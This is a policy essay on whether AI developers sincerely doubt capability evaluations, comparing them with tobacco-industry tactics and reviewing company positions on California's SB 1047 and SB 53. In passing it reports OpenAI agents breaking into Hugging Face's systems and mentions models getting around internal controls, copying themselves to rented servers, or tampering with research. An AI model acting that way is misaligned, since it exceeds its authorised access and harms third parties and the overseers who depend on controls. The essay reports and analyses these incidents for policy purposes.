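The tobacco companies also changed their argument when it stopped being useful. *Tobacco's Secondhand Science of Smoke-Filled Rooms* (Rampton and Stauber, 2004) reports that Philip Morris denied that smoking causes cancer until 1999. By 2007, according to the historian Robert Proctor in *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (Medical Xpress, 2007), the industry was defending itself against lawsuits by arguing that smokers had only themselves to blame because everyone had always known smoking was bad for them. If the industry had sincerely doubted the evidence for decades, it could hardly claim that its customers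 had known the truth all along.

### Where the comparison fails

Some researchers believe that AI companies are following the same path as tobacco and fossil fuel companies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes earlier work that draws on the history of those two industries. According to that work, AI firms concentrate control over data and computing power, fund academic research and sponsor academic events.

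But tobacco companies manufactured uncertainty about a finding that independent scientists had largely settled, whereas much of the doubt about AI evaluations comes from independent researchers and from people who want more regulation. Casper and colleagues, for example, argue that standardized benchmarks are often poor proxies for effects in the real world. They cite a systematic study that found that many tests of a model's harmlessness mostly reflected how capable it was. The California Report describes current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc".

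Independence is a matter of degree, though. Casper and colleagues cite a survey in which most of the computer science faculty sampled had worked for a large technology company or received money from one. Such ties make it harder to tell how many objectors are independent, but they don't explain the doubts these researchers express about the companies' own safety tests.

Uncertainty also has different consequences for AI developers than it had for cigarette companies. Cigarette companies wanted people to conclude that there was no proof of harm and keep smoking. But if a biology test can't show that a model is dangerous, it can't show that the model is safe either, so a developer that stresses the test's weakness gives up a convenient way to reassure the public.

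The California Report declines to suggest that the motives of AI companies match those of tobacco or oil companies. It notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but adds that only time will show whether they follow through. Another reason for caution is that the tobacco case became famous because the industry's doubt was dishonest and the documents came out. An industry that asked for better evidence, got it and accepted the resulting rule would have attracted few historians. The tobacco case can therefore help us recognize convenient doubt, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common such doubt is.

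### Seven tests

Each test in the table looks for behavior that should be easier for a sincere objector than for a convenient one.

| What to check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the objector name a measurement that would suffice? | States a result that would justify a binding rule | Asks only for the science to mature, or sets an impossible standard |
| Does it use the same standard of evidence for its own decisions? | Treats a doubtful test as doubtful when it releases a model | Cites the test as proof of safety, then tells legislators that the test proves nothing |
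| Does it support binding duties that don't need the disputed measure? | Supports penalties for concealing an incident or punishing a whistleblower | Opposes these duties too, and still blames the tests |
| Does it pay for evaluation research and admit outside testers? | Lets outsiders choose the questions and publish the answers | Refuses access, or controls what outsiders study and publish |
| Does it say the same thing in private lobbying? | Asks legislators to fix or remove the unreliable test | Asks mainly for smaller fines and fewer covered companies |
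| Does it change position when someone repairs the defect? | Drops the objection | Replaces it with a new one |
| Does it accept a cost from its own proposal? | Proposes a rule that could delay or penalize its own product | Proposes rules that burden only others |

A legislator can ask an objector what measurement would be enough to justify a binding threshold. A good answer might be that a state may restrict a model once it has broken into a specified test network in 10 of 12 attempts. Someone whose objection is merely convenient benefits from leaving the standard open or putting it out of reach, as Philip Morris did with its epidemiological practices. *Doubt Is Their Product*, Gilbert's (2009) review of a book by David Michaels, describes businesses that want every uncertainty explored before anyone makes a policy decision. In AI, a demand for proof that a model could never help an attacker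 would also put the standard out of reach, since no number of failed attempts can provide that proof. But a vague answer may still be sincere, because a researcher can see that a test is broken without knowing how to build a better one.

Ordinary business decisions can reveal what a company thinks of a test, because the company didn't make them to impress legislators. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the information in such conduct "natural" signals and suggests looking at them as well as at formal commitments. A developer might reasonably demand better evidence from a law than from itself, because it can reverse an internal decision in a day, while a court judgment may last for years. This defense works less well when the developer advertises a model as safe because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, so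 that claim relies more heavily on the test than a law that restricts models after they succeed does.

Support for other binding duties helps separate dislike of AI evaluations from dislike of regulation. Someone can oppose those duties for honest reasons, such as a belief that only Congress should regulate AI, but then the quality of the evaluations isn't their main objection. Support can also mislead, because a company may back a mild duty to prevent a stricter one, or to burden smaller rivals that can't afford the lawyers. The duty needs to be binding because companies can use support for voluntary measures to avoid regulation. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 strategic planning document written for a major UK-based tobacco company showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements didn't work. The companies promoted them anyway,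 to keep out mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments.

Research funding is the easiest of these signals to misread, since the tobacco companies paid for a great deal of research. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses company documents to examine how their lawyers helped choose the projects. Even honest studies can mislead if someone selects them. Suppose a product is harmful and each small study has a 30% chance of missing the harm. A company that pays for 100 studies and publishes only the reassuring ones can release about 30 genuine studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this practice and a subtler one, in which the industry promotes independent research that happens to favor it. In the model, both could be very effective even against policymakers who updated rationally on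 all the evidence they had. Who controls the questions and the publication therefore matters more than how much the company spends. A refusal to admit testers is also ambiguous, because a developer may fear that outsiders will leak its model.

A gap between a company's private and public positions is powerful evidence that its objection is insincere. The California Report describes how the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet in 1980 that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Legislators seldom see such records in time, so the absence of one doesn't show that an objection is sincere. As a partial substitute, they can look at the amendments a company requests. Many of the cuts to SB 53, such as the smaller fines, had nothing to do with measurement, although a trade association's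 requests may not reflect what each of its members wants.

The most direct test of sincerity is to fix the flaw in the evaluations and see whether the objector drops the objection, but improving evaluations takes a long time. The result can also be unclear if the fix is only partial or the new evaluation reveals a new problem. A legislator can make it clearer by asking for a full list of objections at the start. Lofgren's list included federal authority and open-source development, so she could have consistently kept opposing SB 1047 after evaluations improved. An objector who adds a reason only after losing the previous one looks much less sincere. Even dropping an objection doesn't prove sincerity, because someone who objected for convenience might drop it when public opinion turns.

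The last test is whether the objector would bear the burden of their own alternative. A developer that proposes mandatory testing with a government power to delay releases is risking its own launch dates. However, the dollar amount of a burden can mislead. A $5 million compliance cost is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 25% for one that earns $20 million, so the larger company may welcome it. An academic with no product has nothing to lose, so this test is useless for many of the people who doubt AI evaluations most.

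These tests overlap. One large payment to an outside laboratory could count both as support for research and as acceptance of a cost, so a legislator who multiplied the two ratios would count it twice. Support for binding duties and a change of position once the stated flaw is fixed deserve the most weight, and statements and spending deserve less, because the first two require a convenient objector to give up what it wanted.

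### Objections to judging motive

The calculation with two types of objector can still apply even if hardly anyone has a single motive. A developer's chief executive may believe that the tests are bad and also be delighted that this postpones a costly law. Sincerity, as defined here, depends on whether the executive would accept the rule or keep resisting it if the tests became good. The probability of 75% can then stand for the chance that they would accept it.

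Sincerity is harder to judge in a company than in a person, because people within a company can hold different views. Its evaluation team may sincerely distrust a benchmark while its lobbyists use those doubts to stop a bill that the team would support. British American Tobacco shows how far individuals can differ from their employer's policy and from their own past positions. S. J. Green, its head of research, helped run its campaign of denial, later split with the company, and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". A researcher's honesty is therefore weak evidence about what the company will do, even though it is good evidence about the benchmark. A better test is whether the people who set the company's policy would change it if the benchmark were fixed.

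People also come to believe what suits them. The Brown & Williamson document that called doubt a product went on to describe controversy as a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health". That wording may have been cynical or sincere. Someone who has talked themselves into an objection will say the same thing in private as in public, but is still likely to find a new objection once the old one fails. Tests of conduct can catch this pattern, which a search of their correspondence for a lie would miss.

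The most important objection is that an argument's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The tobacco companies were wrong because smoking causes cancer, and they would have been just as wrong if they had sincerely believed what they said. Green's claim that a demand for proof is always a formula for inaction also goes too far, because regulators protect patients by demanding proof from drug companies before allowing a new medicine.

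Attacks on motive can also harm honest researchers. Phillips reported in *Warning* (2007) that an epidemiology journal had asked for papers on threats from organized political interests and received only complaints about anti-tobacco activists. Two submitted articles and Phillips's own experience are thin evidence of how often this happens. The risk is still real in AI. If an evaluator reports that a popular test is invalid, people may treat the report as a favor to industry.

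### When motive still matters

A legislator who can check an argument, for example by having someone rerun a benchmark said to be flawed, has little need to know why someone made it. Motive matters when the legislator has to rely on something they can't check, such as a developer's summary of unpublished test results or its promise to accept a rule later.

Suppose a developer asks the legislature to drop a bill now and promises to support a similar one in two years, when the tests are better. Suppose also that a sincere objector would have a 90% chance of keeping the promise, and an objector of convenience a 20% chance. If the legislator thinks the two types are equally likely, there is a 55% chance that the developer will keep its word. If the developer's conduct has raised the probability that it is sincere to 75%, that chance rises to 72.5%. The difference could decide whether the deal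 is worth making.

The legislator can also rely less on the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about advanced AI, says a government can make a commitment credible by convincing others that it wouldn't want to break its word, or by changing the situation so that breaking it would be unattractive or impossible. The tobacco industry's opponents eventually relied on the second approach. The 1998 settlement between the companies and the states dissolved three industry research bodies, and a 2006 court verdict barred US companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

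A legislature could pass a binding AI threshold now but delay its effect until independent evaluators get consistent results on a specified test. A sincere objector has good reason to accept this, since the threshold would apply only after the problem it raised had been fixed. A convenient objector would have to find another reason to refuse, or accept the law and then try to block the test's certification. To guard against that, the law could set a date by which the certifying agency must either approve the test or publicly explain what is still wrong with it.

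## How developers' conduct fares on the tests

Most companies that fought SB 1047 gave several reasons, and only some put weak measurement near the top. The question of sincerity applies only to companies that relied on the immaturity argument, so this section starts with what each company wrote. Some of their letters also named conditions for accepting a binding rule, and enough time has passed to compare those conditions with what the companies did next.

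### OpenAI and the case for federal rules

In an August letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 mainly because it thought Congress should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks are a national security matter and that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

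Kwon didn't argue that capability tests were unreliable. He came closest when he shared the concerns in Zoe Lofgren's letter, which did make that argument, but the two passages he quoted were about California's economy and companies leaving the state. Wiener complained that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His complaint is nearly right, because Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but didn't say what was wrong with the protocols.

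The federal objection is therefore the one to test. A developer that sincerely wants Congress to regulate AI should support a federal law that binds it. Kwon named three bills that OpenAI supported. By his description, they would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and strengthened AI education, none of which puts a duty on OpenAI. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would at least have made federal testing compulsory, but it gave the government no power to stop a release.

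OpenAI took a similar position on SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also mentioned that OpenAI had just announced it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI. OpenAI would have qualified on the day California adopted the proposal, and the state would have had no means of its own to check whether the company kept its commitments.

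Lehane's case also depended on testing being good enough to use. He wrote that the federal and European bodies could carry out safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do". He may have been right about the state's capacity, but relying on those reviews is nearly the opposite of arguing that evaluation science is too immature for binding thresholds.

### OpenAI after the break-in

On August 21, 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls.

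It had a narrow group of incidents in mind. A model's conduct would count if it could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. It leaves out an agent that shuts down a hospital's computers without touching the patient records, one that tampers with its own developer's research, and a model that copies itself to rented servers without breaching anyone's security.

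The definition is broader than current law in one respect, though. Three of SB 53's four categories of incident apply only after actual harm, while OpenAI's wording requires only that the conduct "could" cause a breach. It is also easy to apply, because an investigator can check a log to see whether an agent got past a password and opened a file, and this should appeal to legislators who distrust capability tests. But the request still concerned "frontier models", so a break-in by a model below California's compute threshold would remain outside the law.

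OpenAI's change of mind may have been sincere. In 2024 it had told the same senator that the federal government should handle the catastrophic risks of frontier models, and now it wanted California to do more. The July attack was a good reason to reconsider. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. The company had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could put stronger controls in place.

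However, OpenAI was already paying that cost, so a law that required the same safeguards of everyone would add little to its bills and might add a lot to a rival's. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI (2025) had made the same point a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state rules, in a post about Lehane's letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The 2026 request would create less of a moat if California kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties, which would spare most startups.

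The timing also fits damage control. OpenAI noticed irregular behavior by its agents in May but asked for a stronger law only after the attack became public. It may have needed those months to understand what had happened, but it may equally have seen no reason to ask until the public knew about the attack.

The request for stronger rules is weak evidence of motive because a developer that had really changed its mind and one that was repairing its reputation would both probably have made it. If a legislator guesses that the first would do so with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7, the request raises a 50% chance of sincerity to only 53%. Kimura thought that the company could want both safety and an advantage, and nothing in the record rules that out. A request for higher fines, or for a definition of "incident" that covered more than the kind OpenAI had already suffered,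 would be stronger evidence, because a company interested only in its image has less reason to make it.

OpenAI has also backed four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors. Someone who thinks evaluation science needs work would be right to support both. How much OpenAI's support shows about its sincerity depends largely on whether the assessments would be compulsory, since a company can ignore a voluntary one it doesn't like.

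### Did Anthropic support SB 1047?

Accounts of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 conflict. Crowell & Moring's law firm alert, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024), lists the company and Elon Musk among the bill's supporters. The company's own letters are more hesitant, and its position changed between July and August.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if legislators made all of its proposed amendments, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. Legislators then made many of the changes, but not all. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it wasn't certain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the arguments for and against the bill but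 did not ask Newsom to sign it.

Anthropic's July letter contains a serious version of the immaturity argument. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, called AI safety "a nascent field" whose best practices were still a matter of original research. As evidence, he said that Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own safety framework, and that applying it to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic promotes this framework as a model for the industry and gains little by admitting its ambiguities, so the admission is more believable than a general complaint about science.

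Dempsey concluded that the state should not yet judge, before any harm occurs, whether a developer's precautions are good enough. He proposed a binding alternative. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, the state could punish them for lying about it or failing to follow it, and they would share liability for a catastrophe if defects in their protocol contributed to it. This proposal passes the test of supporting duties that don't need the disputed measure.

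Some of Anthropic's other requests had little to do with measurement. The table compares several of them with the law California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Would weak measurement justify it? | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Let developers decide what goes into their safety protocols | Yes | Mostly adopted |
| Before any harm, punish mainly dishonesty and failure to publish or follow the protocol | Yes | Mostly adopted |
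| Make developers share liability after a catastrophe | Yes, as a substitute for judging safety in advance | Left out |
| Let a state agency raise the compute and cost thresholds, with no power to lower them | Only if better evidence would show that large models are safer than feared | No agency can change the threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No | Adopted, with 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
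| Remove contractors from the whistleblower protections | No | Adopted |

Anthropic had practical reasons for the last two. Dempsey thought that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident, and that the wording on contractors was broad enough to cover food vendors. Those may be good reasons, but better benchmarks would not have addressed them.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Like OpenAI, it preferred federal rules, but it was unwilling to wait for Congress. The endorsement shows that Anthropic, unlike several trade groups, would back a binding law of the kind it had described. Anthropic also gave up fairly little by endorsing the law, which matched many of its earlier requests and left out the liability rule. Dempsey had called that rule the core of the proposal, and it could have cost Anthropic the most.

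### A condition with a date

Amodei's August letter is unusual in estimating when the objection might stop applying. He wrote that prescriptive rules might make more sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had better-established practices, and mentioned aerospace as an industry where such rules often work.

In June 2026, Anthropic made its aviation-style proposal, which would let the government block a release. A company that was sincere in the 2024 letter would make such a proposal, and few companies volunteer for a regulator that could stop their products.

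The match isn't perfect, because Amodei's condition was about the maturity of safety practices as well as the date, and the AI Security Institute still found several of those practices lagging in October 2026. Anthropic may have decided that the danger had grown enough to outweigh the remaining uncertainty. A leading developer would also find it convenient if regulators built their tests around methods it already used. Under either explanation, though, Anthropic didn't replace its old objection with a new one.

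### The 10^25 proposal

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also proposed that federal rules cover large developers whose models are trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In 2024 it wanted the state to be able only to raise its threshold. The reversal makes sense if the company learned that dangerous capabilities were taking less compute to train, and its own models are evidence of that. It would also make sense if Anthropic wanted the law to cover rivals that train with less compute.

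Anthropic says that the lower threshold would burden it more than most companies. This is plausible, because Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations, so a 10^25 threshold could cover a range of Claude models that California's SB 53 doesn't. But if Anthropic has even one model above 10^26, it already has to maintain a safety framework under SB 53, and the EU's rules already start at 10^25. Its extra work would mostly be assessments and reports for more models. A developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations would have to build the whole system from scratch, at least for the US market. To check Anthropic's claim, a legislator would need its competitors' training totals, which hardly any of them publish.

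In October, former White House adviser David Sacks objected to a bill that he said was drafted by Anthropic and circulating on Capitol Hill. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks has a point on compute alone. At Heim's 2024 chip price, 10^25 operations cost about $12.5 million, which many startups can raise. Smaller training runs could also grow to that size. If a startup's largest run uses 10^24 operations today and its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a rate Epoch AI once estimated for AI models generally, the startup will reach 10^25 in about 20 months.

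A condition based on company size would change this. Under a rule with a revenue test like SB 53's, a startup with revenue below the limit could repeatedly train models above 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations. Anthropic's public proposal is for large developers. Sacks could still be right about the draft if it dropped that limit, or set it low enough that growing startups would soon reach it. The dispute therefore depends on the draft's clause about company size, and settling whether 10^25 is "still the frontier" wouldn't resolve it.

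A high revenue requirement would test both Sacks and Anthropic. If Congress added one, it would limit the law to frontier companies, as Sacks asked, and he should drop this objection. Anthropic should accept it too if it wants to regulate powerful developers more than it wants to burden small ones, although it could fairly worry about a small company with a dangerous model.

### Meta and Google

Meta made the immaturity argument more directly than anyone else. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing in SB 1047, and that the bill required developers to meet standards that didn't exist. His letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, also objected to the obligations on developers who release models for anyone to download.

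Sherman was largely right about the state of testing in 2024. But a month earlier Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks. His position is compatible with that promise if Meta expected to develop the tests before it had to use them, but harder to reconcile with it if he meant that nobody could be asked to test anything without benchmarks. Sherman added that industry and governments were working together on benchmarks, but he didn't say how good the benchmarks would have to be before a law could rely on them.

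In its published complaint, Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. This is a prediction about business investment, and better tests would not change it.

The Markup also found that the large companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, even in lengthy letters. Google declined to comment on them, and OpenAI pointed to its own internal policy. By backing the protections, a company could easily have shown that it objected to the tests and not to the law. Saying little about them doesn't amount to opposing them, but in their reported objections, neither Meta nor Google proposed a binding rule that it would accept in place of SB 1047, whereas Anthropic proposed one the next month.

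### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, opposed nearly every part of SB 1047 in a 14-page letter to Wiener. It disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Measurement is a small part of the letter. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer, mentioned a "lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks" when discussing how hard audits would be for startups. He gave more space to vague wording, criminal penalties and open-source models, and argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by interfering with commerce between states.

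Ramaswamy called the thresholds arbitrary and warned that they would soon cover many startups. Some of his evidence for this is weak. He argued that early-stage startups would exceed the $100 million cost condition because many had raised more than that from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model. He also counted three existing models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4) above 3 × 10^25 operations. They reached that number in their original training, but the bill applied it to the compute used for fine-tuning.

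Ramaswamy had better grounds for worrying about fixed thresholds. He compared the bill to US export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. He also objected to letting an agency update the threshold, because the version of the bill he was discussing gave a new state division that power without any limits. A legislator could answer both complaints by setting rules for the updates, such as a requirement that the threshold only rise. The letter doesn't say whether the firm would then accept the bill.

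Ramaswamy also did not propose a specific binding alternative. He pointed to existing laws against making biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks, and wrote that any AI regulation should focus on "minimizing the risk of negative outcomes". In 2025 the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, criticized SB 53 too, arguing that lawmakers should target harmful uses instead of telling technologists how to build. By then the Legislature had removed the audits, and developers could choose their own tests. The firm remained opposed after most of the requirements it could have objected to for lack of benchmarks were gone, which suggests that measurement was never its main concern. Its preference for regulating uses looks consistent, and may well be sincere.

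### What the trade groups promised

Trade groups came closest to stating a condition that could be checked against later events. In May 2024, *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), a letter from an industry coalition, proposed letting NIST finish its work on AI standards first, after which legislators "could" consider safety protocols tied to them, but it committed nobody to supporting such protocols. In September, *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), a coalition letter asking Newsom for a veto, went further. It promised that the signatories "would even support doing something similar" through an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on standards that NIST's AI Safety Institute had just released.

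SB 53 followed the next year and was weaker than SB 1047 in almost every respect. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had published the September letter, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet took the same position.

This casts doubt on the promise, although opposing a bill unless amended leaves room to support a different version, and the September letter had also insisted on national consistency, which no California bill could fully provide. But the coalition had described the institute's standards as already released while still demanding a veto, and SB 1047 required developers to take the institute's guidance into account, so NIST's unfinished work can't have been the main obstacle by then.

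### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Developers also reveal what they think of capability tests by how they use them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies as of December 2025. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, set capability thresholds. Nine describe when they would halt a release, and eight describe when they would halt development. Meta's policy, for example, is to stop developing a model if the company judges that the model has reached the critical risk threshold and can't reduce the danger.

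If Meta can use tests to decide whether to halt a project worth billions of dollars, it seems odd to call them useless to a legislature. But the charge of inconsistency has to be made company by company. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds by METR's count, so they could reject such thresholds in law without contradicting themselves. The comparison is most awkward for Meta because the quoted part of its objection to SB 1047 concerned tests, while Google's did not. Meta's framework came after its letter, though, and the tests had improved in between.

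Most of the internal thresholds also depend on judgment, unlike a number in a statute. OpenAI's "High" level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021, and somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because the understanding of risk assessment is "nascent and evolving", so it at least applies the immaturity argument to its own rules as well as to outside ones.

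METR names two companies, xAI and Magic, that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Of the nine companies with thresholds, they are also the only two that METR doesn't credit with a commitment to full elicitation. The policies that look most like a legal limit therefore lack the step needed to trust a low score.

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that a test can be well worth using inside a company and still be a terrible basis for a ban, because a mistake does more damage in law than in company policy. A company can revise its policy in a week and use confidential information to overrule a misleading test. Suppose a test wrongly flags one safe model in five, and each week of delay costs the developer $10 million. If the company can clear up a false alarm in a week, using the test costs it an average of $2 million per safe model. If clearing it up takes a year in court,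 the average is $104 million.

That reply is a sound objection to a fixed pass mark in law, but not to a duty to publish a framework and follow it, because the developer can still revise the framework. SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework, and requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define their own measurable risk levels. In both places the law already enforces thresholds that developers chose, without prior agreement on a benchmark.

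All 12 policies provide for updates, so a company whose model is about to cross a threshold can change the threshold. It can do this for good reasons, and according to Constantin, OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules because of what its agents did. But an outsider who sees only the new version can't easily tell whether the company was fixing a flaw or making an excuse. Confidential judgment has the same weakness, and much can depend on it, as events at Anthropic in November 2026 show.

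### Anthropic's own threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. The company crosses it if it observes or expects a large enough acceleration. There is no accepted benchmark for this, and the evidence consists mostly of internal records that outsiders would not normally see.

Anthropic gave METR access to some of those records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

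Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Several of Anthropic's actions count in its favor. It let a critic look at its records and publish an unflattering conclusion. It then relied on a forecast to apply a threshold, when it could have argued that the measurements were too uncertain to act on. It made the statement in a securities filing, where a false claim can lead to lawsuits. A company that thought immature measures were unfit for any serious decision would not have acted this way.

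The same events are also the best argument against leaving such judgments to the developer. Anthropic's August report was the confidential judgment of people with full access to the data, and METR found that it had erred in the direction that made the company look safer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's summary. The order of events proves little, since five days is a short time to prepare a statement for a securities filing and Anthropic may have reached its decision before METR published. But without METR, nobody outside the company could have known that the August figures were too low.

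OpenAI's pause in its work on Astra is a similar case with less outside checking. The company treated a doubtful cybersecurity result as a reason for caution, as the test of equal standards requires, even though pausing put it at some disadvantage.

### Critics with employers

Researchers who criticize thresholds can have interests too. Sara Hooker was working for Cohere, which builds models, when she argued against compute thresholds, but it isn't obvious which position would have served the company. A high compute threshold exempts companies with smaller models, so Cohere might have gained from keeping one. Hooker argued that small models can be as risky as large ones. If legislators acted on that argument, they would expose more companies like Cohere to regulation, unless they responded by dropping the rules altogether, which is the only case in which the argument would help Cohere.

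Some defenders of particular measures also work for AI developers. Epoch AI's analysis of compute thresholds had co-authors at Google DeepMind. When Kaplan of Anthropic criticized pretraining loss as a way to pace the industry, he was criticizing a rival's idea, but his objection holds whoever makes it. Hooker's employer matters little to her claim about small models, because anyone can check it against public benchmark scores. A reader has more reason to ask what Anthropic stands to gain from any figure it gives for the compute used to train Claude, because nobody outside the company can check it.
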